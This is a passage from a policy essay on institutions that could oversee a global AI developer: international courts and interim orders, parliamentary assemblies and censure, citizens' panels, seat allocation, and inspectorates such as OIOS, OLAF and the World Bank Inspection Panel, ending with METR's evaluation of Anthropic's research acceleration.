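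The Authority argued that deciding whether to question a contractor was a discretionary act, which Article 189 bars the judges from reviewing. On July 18 the Chamber found that it probably had jurisdiction. It said it would not judge whether NORI had broken its contract, but that the Authority had no discretion to ignore due process. The judges unanimously ordered the Authority to follow fair procedures and explain its questions, but let the inquiry continue.

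Two days later the Authority's council extended NORI's contract by five years, according to the Pacific news agency PINA. Antsygina, in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted*, sees a modest shift of power toward contractors. The Chamber could still change its mind about jurisdiction when it hears the full case. Greenpeace complains that the lawsuits distract from the company's American plans, and Antsygina accepts that the suits serve strategic purposes as well as protecting contractors' rights.

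A court on this model would mostly hear from an AI developer's contractors and large customers, who might use it to resist the developer's safety rules. The public would have no way to defend those rules in court. The simplest fix would be to give standing to someone who represents the public, such as an independent advocate with access to the developer's records.

The treaty would also need to distinguish carefully between the developer's duties and the decisions left to its discretion. Suppose the developer's safety policy required staff to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. Judges could stop a release if the staff had skipped the test, but could probably not overrule the staff's opinion that a mediocre result was good enough. This would leave technical judgments to the staff, but some of the most dangerous decisions would go unreviewed. The treaty could let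 the court review more of them by setting firm conditions for a release, such as a passing score or the written agreement of outside evaluators.

### Advisory opinions of the International Court of Justice

Only states can be parties to a dispute before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), so nobody could sue a global AI developer there. The Court can also give advisory opinions on legal questions, but only authorized UN bodies and agencies can request them. The General Assembly and the Security Council may ask about any legal question, while other bodies may ask only about questions within the scope of their work. In 1996 the Court refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about the legality of nuclear weapons because the subject lay outside the organization's activities.

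An advisory opinion can still settle a dispute if the organization wants to obey the law. In 1959 the assembly of what is now the International Maritime Organization elected a safety committee without Liberia or Panama. The organization's treaty reserved at least eight seats for the largest ship-owning nations, and both countries were among the eight largest by registered tonnage. The assembly asked the ICJ for an opinion, and in 1960 the court found that the election had broken the treaty. The organization then replaced the committee.

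States have been less willing to comply when an advisory opinion went against their interests. In 2019 the Court advised that Britain should end its administration of the Chagos Islands as rapidly as possible, and Britain ignored the six-month deadline that the General Assembly then set. Advisory opinions do not normally bind anyone, though a treaty can make them binding for particular disputes. They are also slow. The Chagos opinion took about 20 months, and an AI developer could release several generations of models in that time.

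### What the AI proposals provide

The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a dispute procedure but no court. A member state that suspects another of a violation notifies that state, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If this doesn't resolve the dispute, the complaining state can take it to the Executive Council, which can demand more monitoring, make a state give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. The council may also recommend "Protective Actions", which can include military attacks on data centres.

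These short deadlines would help in an emergency, but the procedure covers misconduct by states, not by the agency. A state that thinks the agency is taking too long to review a training run may appeal to "the Director or the Executive Council", which means asking the agency to review its own delay. Individuals and companies cannot complain at all. The article also does not require council members to step aside from disputes they are party to, which matters most for the five states with permanent seats.

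The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would confine very high-risk AI to a joint international laboratory, so it is closer to a monopoly. It lists "an adjudication mechanism to settle disputes" among the institutions states might set up, along with a council, a scientific commission, a standards agency and the laboratory. That leaves open whether anyone could sue the laboratory. The published summary of *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan for preventing human extinction from AI, calls for international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between states. The summary leaves dispute settlement to the detailed plan.

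### A worked example

Suppose hospitals in Kenya, which is not a member, use the developer's model to suggest drug doses. The developer updates the model, and the new version occasionally suggests ten times the right dose. A patient is injured, and both the patient and the Kenyan government want a judge to suspend the new version everywhere.

| Court | The patient | Kenya's government |
|---|---|---|
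| Kenyan courts | Yes, unless Kenyan law gives the developer immunity | Same |
| US courts | Only if immunity is limited and the core of the claim is in the United States | Same |
| A court with the EU's rules | Probably not, because the update affects many patients | On roughly the same terms as a private claimant |
| A court with the Seabed Chamber's rules | No, without a contract | No, without joining the treaty |
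| International Court of Justice | No | Not against the developer |

The Kenyan courts look the most promising, because a treaty that Kenya has not joined cannot oblige it to grant immunity. But the developer would probably ask for immunity in return for access to the model, and Kenya might not be able to refuse. Even if the developer had no immunity, a Kenyan judge could not control data centres in other countries. The judge could order Kenyan hospitals to stop using the model, but that would protect only their patients.

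Under the Seabed Chamber's rules, a hospital that bought access directly from the developer would have the best chance of being allowed to sue, because it would have a contract. But it might not want to sue the only supplier of the best medical AI. A treaty could instead let any state, member or not, sue over serious harm on its territory. Hostile states might then file weak cases to slow the developer down, so a single judge could screen out claims with no real evidence of harm.

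If a court accepted the case, it could ask whether the safety policy required a test of drug doses after each update and whether the developer had done one. It would not need to decide how to build a medical model. Choosing a remedy would need more thought, because suspending the model everywhere would also take it away from hospitals it was helping, and some patients could die as a result. The judge could instead order the developer to return to the previous version for drug doses until it had corrected the error. This would work only if the developer had kept that version available.

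### Judging technical evidence

In the seabed case, the Authority argued that it was "best placed and best informed" to decide how to use its compliance powers. A global AI developer could make this argument with more justification, because most of the leading experts might work for it. Judges can appoint their own experts, and under the Law of the Sea Convention two or more can sit with a court without a vote. But it would be hard to find experts who understood the newest models and had no ties to the developer.

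Judges can avoid part of the problem by examining how an organization reached its decision. In 2014 the ICJ had to decide whether Japan was killing whales in the Antarctic for scientific research, as it claimed. The Court heard experts from both sides and asked whether the programme's design was reasonable in relation to Japan's stated aims, without trying to settle what good whale research would look like. Japan could not properly explain why it needed to kill as many whales as it planned, and the Court ordered it to revoke the permits.

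Similar questions would work for many disputes about AI. A court could ask why the staff had tested one version of a model and released another, why they had lowered a pass mark after seeing the results, or how they had checked that the model did not behave better when it recognized a test. The court would need technical advice to pursue these questions, but not a better laboratory than the developer's. The questions would be much less useful if the developer had followed a sensible procedure but nobody had thought to test for the danger.

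### Interim measures

Judges can issue interim measures, which are temporary orders that protect the claimant's rights until the final judgment. These matter because courts take years to decide a case, while AI developers move in weeks. In the seabed case, NORI had to show that the Chamber probably had jurisdiction, that the right it claimed was plausible, and that there was "a real and imminent risk" of irreparable harm to that right. The Chamber ruled 43 days after NORI filed, which would fit within the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes.

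Some international courts can issue interim orders quickly. The president of the EU's General Court can suspend a measure before the institution that adopted it has replied. In the LaGrand case, Germany asked the ICJ on March 2, 1999 to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen. The Court issued the order the next day without a hearing, but Arizona executed him later the same day. The order failed because the United States did not obey it, although the ICJ confirmed in 2001 that its interim orders are binding.

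Hasty orders can also have unintended effects. On June 29 the president of the Seabed Disputes Chamber told both sides not to do anything that might hinder a later ruling. The Authority responded by suspending work on NORI's contract extension, which NORI badly wanted, although the contract would expire on July 22. The Authority's commission returned to the application only after several more letters. A vague order to an AI developer to "preserve the situation" could stop it from fixing a dangerous fault, so the order would have to specify what must stop and what may continue.

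An interim order cannot stop a release that the claimant learns of only afterwards. An AI treaty could therefore require a pause between the decision to release a model and the release, with notice to every member. The pause would matter most before the developer publishes model weights. EU law requires a similar pause for public contracts. An authority that has chosen a winning bidder generally has to wait at least ten days before signing, and if a losing bidder challenges the choice in that time, the authority cannot sign until the reviewing body has ruled at least on interim measures.

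The Law of the Sea Convention makes the Seabed Disputes Chamber's decisions enforceable in each member state like judgments of that state's highest court. If an AI treaty copied this rule, a national court could enforce an order to suspend a model at data centres in its territory. If the developer refused, the host government would still have to be willing and able to shut the data centres down.

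## Parliamentary assemblies and citizens' panels

Judges can stop an organization from breaking its rules, but not from making bad decisions that are lawful. National parliaments debate such decisions and can remove the people who made them. About a third of the major international organizations also have a parliamentary assembly, but most of these assemblies can only debate and pass non-binding resolutions. A few can compel an organization to act, and the European Parliament is by far the most powerful.

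### What the European Parliament can compel

Voters in the EU's member states elect the European Parliament's 720 members every five years. *The European Parliament's oversight powers* (Pichon and Rasmussen, 2025) describes ten ways members can supervise the European Commission.

The European Parliament and the Council of Ministers adopt the EU's budget together, so either can block it. Each year, after the EU's auditors report, the Parliament also votes on discharge, its formal approval of how the Commission managed a past budget. Refusing discharge puts the Commission's failures on record but doesn't oblige anyone to resign.

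The Parliament also votes on who runs the Commission. National leaders propose a president, who needs a majority of all the Parliament's members (361 votes). The Parliament then votes on the commissioners as a group, and it approved the present ones in November 2024 by 370 votes to 282, according to Sieps' *The Centre Is Holding* (2026). Before that vote, its committees question each candidate in public. The treaties do not mention these hearings, but the Parliament can threaten to reject the whole group. In 2004 this threat got the Italian and Latvian candidates replaced.

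The European Parliament has limited power to investigate. A quarter of its members can ask for a temporary committee of inquiry into suspected breaches of EU law, but the committee cannot force witnesses to appear. When a committee investigated governments' use of the Pegasus spyware in 2022, the Polish government refused to meet its delegation. An inquiry into a global AI developer would achieve little if the developer's staff could refuse to answer questions.

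The Parliament's strongest power is the motion of censure, which forces the whole Commission to resign if it passes. One-tenth of the members can propose one. According to *The European Parliament's powers* (Del Monte, 2024), it passes only with two-thirds of the votes cast, and these must also come from a majority of all members. If all 720 members voted for or against, censure would need 480 votes, so 241 votes against would save the Commission. A president who needed 361 votes to take office can therefore stay in office after losing that majority.

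The Parliament cannot censure an individual commissioner. It can ask the president to dismiss one, and the president must either do so or explain the refusal. A censured Commission stays in office to handle "current business", a phrase the treaties don't define, until its successors take over. If an AI treaty copied this rule, a dismissed leadership might argue that a training run already under way was current business and finish it.

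### The fall of the Santer Commission

The European Parliament has never passed a motion of censure, but it did bring down a Commission in 1999. According to *The Fall of the Santer Commission (part 1)*, a history from the European University Institute, the dispute began when the auditors would not confirm that payments from the 1996 budget had been legal and regular, and the Parliament postponed discharge in March 1998. Allegations of fraud and favouritism followed. Many concerned Édith Cresson, a former French prime minister, who had given a friend a job at the Commission. Jacques Santer, the Commission's president, felt he had no way to make her resign.

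In December 1998 the Parliament voted down a proposal to grant discharge. The Socialists, its largest group, then proposed a censure motion that they intended to vote against, so that its defeat would show confidence in the Commission. They later withdrew it, but other members forced a vote on a second motion in January, which failed by 293 votes to 232.

Santer had meanwhile suggested that the Parliament and the Commission review the allegations jointly, but the Parliament took control of the review. It chose five outside experts, set their terms and picked their staff, while the Commission did little except share the cost. The experts reported on March 15, 1999, less than two months later, according to EUI's *The Fall of the Santer Commission (part 2)*. Near the end of their report, they wrote that it was becoming "difficult to find anyone who has even the slightest sense of responsibility".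 The Socialist leader, Pauline Green, warned that her group would now vote the Commission out unless all the commissioners resigned (European Sources Online calls this the "knock-out blow"). They resigned that night.

The Parliament had the same formal powers in January, when the motion failed, as in March, when the Commission resigned. The experts' report changed the outcome because the Socialists could no longer dismiss the charges as an attack on commissioners from their own party. One of Santer's aides thought it very unjust that a single sentence in a fairly measured report had brought down the Commission, and he may have been right. But an assembly overseeing a global AI developer would probably need the power to appoint experts and set them a deadline more than any other power, because its members could not judge a safety test themselves.

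Party rivalry also helped. Germany's Christian Democrats had no commissioner of their own to protect, and Santer believed the affair would have been settled at once if they had. A council has no such party rivalry, because only governments sit on it. In an assembly, members of the American opposition could join Japanese or German members in questioning a developer that the American government was defending.

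EUI's *The Fall of the Santer Commission (part 3)* credits the crisis with a new anti-fraud office and better access for the Parliament to documents on fraud. But new spending controls became so heavy that some officials preferred to give up projects. Most of the old commissioners stayed on as caretakers for six months, until September. That would be a long time to leave discredited leaders in charge of frontier AI, even with limited powers.

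### Four failed motions against von der Leyen

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president since 2019, survived four motions of censure between July 2025 and January 2026.

| Date | Main complaint | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 10, 2025 | Secrecy over the purchase of Covid-19 vaccines | 175 | 360 | 18 |
| October 9, 2025 | Trade policy (motion from the far right) | 179 | 378 | 37 |
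| October 9, 2025 | Trade policy and Gaza (motion from the left) | 133 | 383 | 78 |
| January 22, 2026 | Trade deal with the South American bloc Mercosur | 165 | 390 | 10 |

The Brussels think tank CEPS (2025) reported that the first motion came mainly from far-right members. The Parliament published the October results in *MEPs reject motions of censure against the European Commission*, and Bonini (2026) reported those from January in *European Parliament saves von der Leyen for the fourth time*. None of the motions won even half of the 361 votes needed for censure.

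The censure motions still had some effect. In July, some of von der Leyen's centrist supporters used the motion to extract policy promises before voting for her, according to DW's *EU's von der Leyen sails through no-confidence vote* (2025). *Powers of the European Parliament* (2026), from the Parliament's research service (EPRS), notes a suggestion that members now use censure more to apply pressure than to remove anyone. But if a small group proposes a motion every few months and loses heavily, members may come to treat even a serious charge as routine.

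The Parliament had more success with a narrower power. The day before the January vote, it asked the EU's Court of Justice to check whether the Mercosur agreement was legal. The request needed only an ordinary majority, and Euronews (2026) called it a significant setback for the Commission. Many members evidently wanted to challenge the agreement without removing the people who had signed it. An assembly overseeing an AI developer would benefit from similar powers, such as the power to send a planned release to outside evaluators or a disputed decision to a court.

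### Assemblies that can only advise

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, consists of members of national parliaments who meet four times a year. It elects the judges of the European Court of Human Rights from lists that governments submit. On most other matters it makes recommendations to a committee of ministers, which can ignore them.

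In 2005 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe asked Dick Marty, a Swiss senator, to investigate reports that the CIA was holding prisoners secretly in Europe. He could not summon anyone, so he used flight records and talked to intelligence officials. He concluded that 14 European governments had colluded in the secret transfer of prisoners, and that Poland and Romania had hosted CIA prisons. Both countries denied it, but the European Court of Human Rights later ruled against them. Marty's method depended on flight records held by third parties, and an AI developer that ran its models in its own data centres might leave far fewer records with outsiders.

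The assembly has also shown that parliamentarians can be vulnerable to improper influence. In 2013 it rejected a critical report on political prisoners in Azerbaijan by 125 votes to 79. Independent investigators later reported strong suspicions that some members had acted corruptly in Azerbaijan's favour. A developer with contracts and jobs to offer would have even more to tempt parliamentarians with.

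The Pan-African Parliament, the assembly of the African Union, has met since 2004. Each member country's parliament sends five delegates, who can adopt only non-binding resolutions. In 2014 African leaders agreed on a protocol that would let the delegates draft model laws for national parliaments to consider. It needed 28 ratifications, but only about half that many countries had ratified it by 2023.

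East Africa is an exception. Any member of the East African Legislative Assembly can introduce a bill, and Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, considers the European Parliament the only body the assembly can really be compared with. But a bill becomes law only if the heads of state assent to it.

### Why governments create weak parliaments

*The Rise of International Parliaments* (Schimmelfennig et al., 2020) studied the most relevant international organizations and several cases in depth. It found that governments create international parliaments mainly to make an organization look democratic, while avoiding real constraints on themselves.

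The members of ECOWAS, West Africa's regional organization, agreed in 1993 to create a parliament, largely copying the EU, although fewer than a third of them were democracies. The parliament first met in 2001. Among international parliaments, only the European and Central American ones can veto appointments to an organization's key posts.

General-purpose organizations, which try to unite a region and can keep taking on new subjects, tend to have parliaments, while organizations with one defined task usually do not. In a sample of 73 organizations, 22 of the 31 general-purpose ones had a parliament by 2010, compared with 3 of the other 42.

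A global AI developer would need a parliamentary assembly if its models came to affect schools, hospitals and armies in every member state. Its founders could easily decide that experts were enough, because on paper it would have a single task. Founders who did create an assembly would probably give it few powers, and waiting for those powers to grow would be risky. The European Parliament took several decades to become powerful, and it started with an unusual advantage because its predecessor could already dismiss the executive. An AI treaty would need to give its assembly such powers from the start.

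### Dividing the seats

The founders would also have to divide the seats among countries. The table compares three formulas for an imaginary assembly with only four members.

| Country | Population (millions) | Equal seats | By population | By square root of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,460 | 25% | 78.3% | 58.8% |
| United States | 347 | 25% | 18.6% | 28.6% |
| Kenya | 57 | 25% | 3.1% | 11.6% |
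| Iceland | 0.4 | 25% | 0.02% | 1.0% |

If every country has the same number of seats, each Icelander has 3,650 times as much representation as each Indian. Allocating seats by population treats individuals equally but leaves Iceland with almost none. Allocating them by the square root of population falls in between, giving each Icelander about 60 times as much representation as each Indian.

In 1946 the British geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed giving countries in a world assembly votes in proportion to the square root of their population. If people vote within their own country, and the country then casts all its votes for the winning side, a citizen influences the world result only if their own vote decides the national one. When *n* people each vote as if tossing a coin, the chance that one vote breaks a tie is roughly 0.8 divided by the square root of *n*. If everyone votes, that is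 about 1 in 800 in Iceland and 1 in 48,000 in India. An Indian's vote is therefore 60 times less likely to decide the national result, and giving India 60 times Iceland's weight in the assembly makes up for this.

The argument works only with many countries, so that a country's influence roughly matches its weight. With just these four, India alone would have a majority and the others would have no influence. The argument also assumes that voters act independently, but opinions move together, and elections in large countries are much less close than they would be if each voter tossed a coin.

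Penrose's reasoning applies when each country votes as a bloc, as it does in a council. Members of an assembly can vote with their party instead, so two Indian members may vote on opposite sides. Allocating seats by population therefore makes more sense in an assembly, perhaps with a minimum for small countries. The European Parliament uses a compromise of this kind. Germany has 96 seats, or one for roughly 870,000 people, and Malta has six, or one for fewer than 100,000.

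### Fixed weights

If AI lets populations grow faster, any voting formula based on population could also allow the fastest-growing country to take control of the project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) points out that a country might create large numbers of digital citizens, or raise children with artificial wombs and robot carers. The paper therefore proposes fixing each country's share of the votes in advance.

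It also rejects giving each country an equal vote, estimating that around 100 countries would then have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. The number is closer to 60 among UN members, but the imbalance would still be large.

Forethought acknowledges that fixed shares become unfair as real populations change. In Britain before 1832, for example, Old Sarum, a nearly deserted hill, sent two members to Parliament while Manchester sent none. A treaty could update the shares every ten years, limit how much any country could gain each time, and leave out digital citizens until member countries agreed on how to count them. This would allow for ordinary growth but make it very hard to gain votes by manufacturing voters.

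### A coalition of democracies or all of humanity

Forethought would also limit control to a coalition of democracies. It argues that the possibility of a project becoming a world government makes such a coalition more desirable, but not that it is the best option overall. Its most practical reason is that the United States would be unlikely to give up enough power for a global democracy, and might build AGI alone if others insisted on one.

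The paper also argues that a global democracy would add relatively little. Going from one ruler to 100 million voters multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. Finally, it cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join the project.

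The obvious objection is that the coalition leaves out most of humanity, since the nine founders in Forethought's own plan have about 9 percent of the world's population. Each person in the other 91 percent has as much to lose as someone in the coalition, but including them looks like a small addition if we measure progress by how many times larger the group becomes. By that measure, Britain had most of the benefit of democracy after 1832, when about one person in 30 could vote, but the people without a vote disagreed.

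Forethought can reply that its argument is about the diversity of moral views, and that a population of a few hundred million already includes most of them. It also wants outsiders to receive major benefits and credible promises that the project will respect their sovereignty. These promises would be more credible if outsiders could enforce them.

The survey supports denying votes to dictatorships more than it supports excluding other democracies. Adding India and Brazil alone would raise the share of people represented from 9 to about 30 percent. An assembly could also admit outside countries before the council did, for instance by letting their delegates ask questions and start inquiries but not vote on dismissals. The United States would give up little, and billions of people would at least have delegates who could ask questions on their behalf.

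### The campaign for a UN parliamentary assembly

The Campaign for a United Nations Parliamentary Assembly, which began in 2007 and has the support of many current and former parliamentarians, wants an assembly for the whole world. Under its plan, national parliaments would at first send delegates to an advisory body, and countries could later hold direct elections. The UN General Assembly could create the body under Article 22 of the UN Charter, which lets it set up subsidiary organs. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto this, but the General Assembly has not done it.

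Critics object that many national parliaments are not freely elected, so their delegates would repeat their governments' positions. Starting with an advisory body also relies on that body gradually gaining power, which international parliaments have rarely done. Most designs for a global AI developer rest on a separate treaty, so a UN assembly could criticize the developer but would have no power over it unless that treaty provided some.

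### Assemblies chosen by lot

Another way to represent the world is to choose people at random, as courts choose juries. The Global Assembly of 2021 did this for climate policy. Its organizers drew 100 places at random, favoring densely populated areas. Local groups recruited candidates near each place, and a second draw produced 100 members from 49 countries with a suitable mix of ages and backgrounds. They deliberated online for 68 hours over about 11 weeks, with interpreters, and presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow. The assembly showed that people with very different lives and levels of schooling could work together on a technical subject. But it had no formal role in the negotiations, and it is hard to identify a decision it changed.

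Technology companies have tried similar exercises. In 2022 Meta had more than 6,000 people in 32 countries discuss how to deal with bullying in virtual reality. Meta chose the question and was free to ignore the answers.

National citizens' assemblies have achieved more when politicians committed to a next step. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 randomly chosen members and a chair recommended legalizing abortion. A parliamentary committee examined its proposals, the government called a referendum, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on 150 citizens' climate proposals "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others.

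A citizens' panel would be well suited to the value judgements in a model spec. Its members would not seek re-election, so the developer's head could not win them over by promising to help their next campaign. The council could be required to vote on each recommendation and publish its reasons for any it rejects. Someone other than the developer would have to choose the questions and expert witnesses, and preferably supply the translation software.

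The panel should also be larger than 100. If the world were evenly split on a question, a random sample of 100 could be off by ten percentage points, while a sample of 1,000 would usually be within three. Only about one in 200 panels of 100 people would include someone from Iceland.

Even with enough members, a panel would be too slow for some decisions. The Global Assembly's 11 weeks of deliberation, not counting recruitment, would take up most of the 90-day maximum wait that Amodei proposes. A standing panel whose members served for a year could begin at once, but the developer would know who the members were and could lobby them.

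## Independent inspectors, auditors and outside evaluators

Councils, courts and assemblies depend on others to find the facts. In 1999 the European Parliament had to appoint five experts before it could properly judge the Santer Commission. A permanent inspectorate would already know the organization and could start investigating before a scandal broke. Its usefulness depends on who appoints its head, who pays for it, which sites it may enter and which records it may copy, whether it can publish without permission, and who must act on its findings.

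### Four existing inspectorates

The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) audits the UN's programmes and investigates its staff. The European Court of Auditors, which is not a court despite its name, checks the EU's accounts. The European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF) investigates fraud against the EU budget and serious misconduct by EU staff. The World Bank Inspection Panel hears complaints from people who believe that a project has harmed them because the Bank broke its own rules.

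| | OIOS | Court of Auditors | OLAF | Inspection Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Secretary-general, with the General Assembly's approval | Council of Ministers, from national nominees | European Commission, after consulting the Parliament and Council | The Bank's board, from the president's nominees |
| Term | Five years, once | Six years, renewable | Seven years, once | Five years, once |
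| Who pays | The UN | The EU | The EU, through the Commission | The Bank |
| Access | UN records, staff and premises | Records and premises of EU bodies and of anyone receiving EU money | EU offices without notice, and companies' premises | The Bank's staff and files, and project sites if the country consents |
| Publication | Most audits, but not investigations | Yes, with the audited body's replies | Rarely | After the board has considered the report |
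| Who must act | The secretary-general and UN managers | The Commission, under pressure from the Parliament | The employer or national prosecutors | The Bank's board |

The heads of the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) and the EU's anti-fraud office (OLAF) serve a single term, so they don't have to please anyone to win another. Members of the European Court of Auditors can be reappointed, so those who want another term have to please the governments that choose them. In 2016 the Council appointed Leo Brincat, a former Maltese minister, to the court although the European Parliament had voted against him.

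An inspector with a secure job may still have little control over their own office. Inga-Britt Ahlenius, a Swedish auditor who led the UN's internal oversight office (OIOS) from 2005 to 2010, wanted to hire an American former prosecutor as head of investigations. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon's office blocked the appointment because all the candidates on her shortlist were men. When she left, Ahlenius wrote a long memo accusing Ban of undermining the office's independence. His objection may have been sincere, but he should not have had a say in who investigated his own staff. A treaty for a global AI developer should let the chief inspector hire and fire without the executive head's approval.

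OLAF has the strongest right of entry of the four. In 1999 the European Central Bank tried to avoid it by deciding that only the bank's own auditors would investigate fraud there, arguing that it needed to be independent. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the decision in 2003, holding that the bank's independence protected its monetary policy but did not exempt it from EU rules against fraud. An AI developer would probably make a similar argument about security, so its treaty should state in advance that inspectors may enter every laboratory and data centre.

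None of the four inspectorates can issue orders. The Court of Auditors estimated that 5.6 percent of the EU's 2023 spending broke the rules, mostly through error rather than fraud, and gave an adverse opinion on it, but the Parliament still granted the Commission discharge. This lack of power is tolerable for farm payments, because the EU can recover some of the money later. Inspectors overseeing a dangerous training run would need the power to suspend it briefly while the council decided.

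Inspectors also need oversight. In 2021 the Court of Justice took away two-thirds of the pension of Karel Pinxten, a former member of the Court of Auditors, for misusing expenses and other breaches of duty. OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, had investigated him. Two inspectorates with separate heads can investigate each other, which is a good reason to have more than one.

### The Narmada dam

The World Bank created its Inspection Panel after a dispute over the Sardar Sarovar dam on the Narmada river in western India. In 1985 the Bank agreed to provide $450 million for the dam and its canals. The reservoir would force at least 100,000 people to move, and many had no formal title to their land, so they risked getting little or no compensation. Protests in India and abroad led the Bank to commission an independent review in 1991, chaired by Bradford Morse, a former head of the UN Development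 Programme.

The review reported in June 1992 that the Bank had broken its own policies on resettlement and the environment, and recommended that it step back from the project. The Bank's staff had known about many of these problems for years. The board nevertheless voted to continue the loan if India met certain conditions within six months. In March 1993, shortly before the deadline, India gave up the rest of the loan.

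The board set up the Panel that September, after members of the US Congress had threatened to withhold money from the Bank. Two or more people from a project area can complain to the Panel. They do not have to show that the harm singles them out, which largely removes a problem that claimants face in the EU's courts. Panel members cannot have worked for the Bank in the previous two years, and can never work for it afterwards.

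The Bank withdrew from Arun III, a dam planned in Nepal, in 1995 after the Panel's first investigation. A later case went less well for the complainants. In 2000 the Panel criticized a plan to resettle about 58,000 poor farmers in an area of western China where Tibetans and Mongols lived. When the board asked for further changes, China withdrew its request for a $40 million loan and said it would use its own money. India also went on to finish Sardar Sarovar without the Bank. In both countries the inspection ended the Bank's involvement but did not protect the people who had complained.

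Borrowers could leave the Bank's oversight because they had other sources of money. Customers of a single global AI developer would have no comparable alternative, so findings against the developer might have more effect. But the Panel examines only whether the Bank complies with its own policies. An AI developer under similar review could avoid embarrassing findings by writing vaguer policies, so someone else should have to approve any change to them.

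### The UNOPS scandal

The UN Office for Project Services (UNOPS) builds roads and clinics and buys supplies for governments and other UN agencies. It funds itself through the fees it charges them. Under Grete Faremo, a former Norwegian justice minister who became its head in 2014, UNOPS charged more than it spent and built up large reserves. Its managers decided to invest some of this money in housing and renewable energy.

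UNOPS committed about $58.8 million to companies linked to one British businessman, David Kendrick, who promised to build more than a million cheap homes in Asia, Africa and the Caribbean. It also gave $3 million to an ocean charity run by his daughter. Few if any of the homes were built, and by 2022 UNOPS expected to lose at least $22 million. The *New York Times* reported this in May 2022, and Faremo resigned within days. OIOS investigated her deputy, Vitaly Vanshelboim, who had run the investment programme, and the UN dismissed him in 2023.

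UNOPS had four oversight bodies: an internal audit and investigations group, an advisory committee on audit, a board of 36 governments and the UN's external auditors. But the head of the internal group reported to Faremo, who had backed the investments. The external auditors had warned before 2022 that UNOPS was placing too much money with one partner. The board received this warning but did not have to respond, and it divided its time between UNOPS and two larger UN agencies.

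UNOPS's reserves made the problem worse because governments usually look closely at a budget when they have to pay for it, and UNOPS was spending a surplus it had earned itself. A global AI developer that sold access to its models could have a far larger surplus. Its inspectors would therefore need authority over everything the developer does with its money and computing power, including work that never appears in a budget request.

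*The Spread of Bureaucratic Oversight Mechanisms across Intergovernmental Organizations* (2010), by the political scientist Alexandru Grigorescu, tracks when international organizations set up offices for audit, investigation, inspection and evaluation. These offices spread quickly from the 1990s onward and are now common, so the founders of a global AI developer would very likely create an inspectorate of some kind. But their spread is weak evidence that oversight has improved, because UNOPS would also count as an organization with an oversight office.

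### METR's assessment of Anthropic

No international inspectorate has examined a frontier AI developer, but some companies have let in outside evaluators. In 2026 Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. At the time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

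METR's evaluators carried out the study between August 12 and October 29, putting in roughly as much work as 2.5 full-time employees would, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times. A passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) lists the data they received, including measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. They worked from these records and did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

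METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was an index combining many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other plausible ways of analysing the index gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

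Inside access changed what METR could conclude. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which, as Brinsa describes it, the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was defensible, but a reader of the private version would have been more worried.

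The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI roughly doubles the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, on November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Outsiders can't tell how much METR's review influenced this. Anthropic had already told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

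The public has to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence removed, which included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. The public version also lacks the reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI. Even Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, had not seen the full version.

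Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers go faster. This concern is reasonable, since publishing them might have sped up the race that worries METR, but it does not justify hiding them from every overseer. A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report, and Anthropic declined. On December 4 its chair, Liam Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

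A single global AI developer would have less excuse than competing companies for withholding details from published evaluation reports, since only secret projects could learn from those details. Its treaty could require it to give the full reports to the council and to a few assembly members with security clearances.

### The limits of voluntary access

METR had good access because Anthropic chose to give it. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check midway through the project of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion about that division. The check would have tested how seriously the company takes safety, and an inspector with legal powers could have insisted on it.

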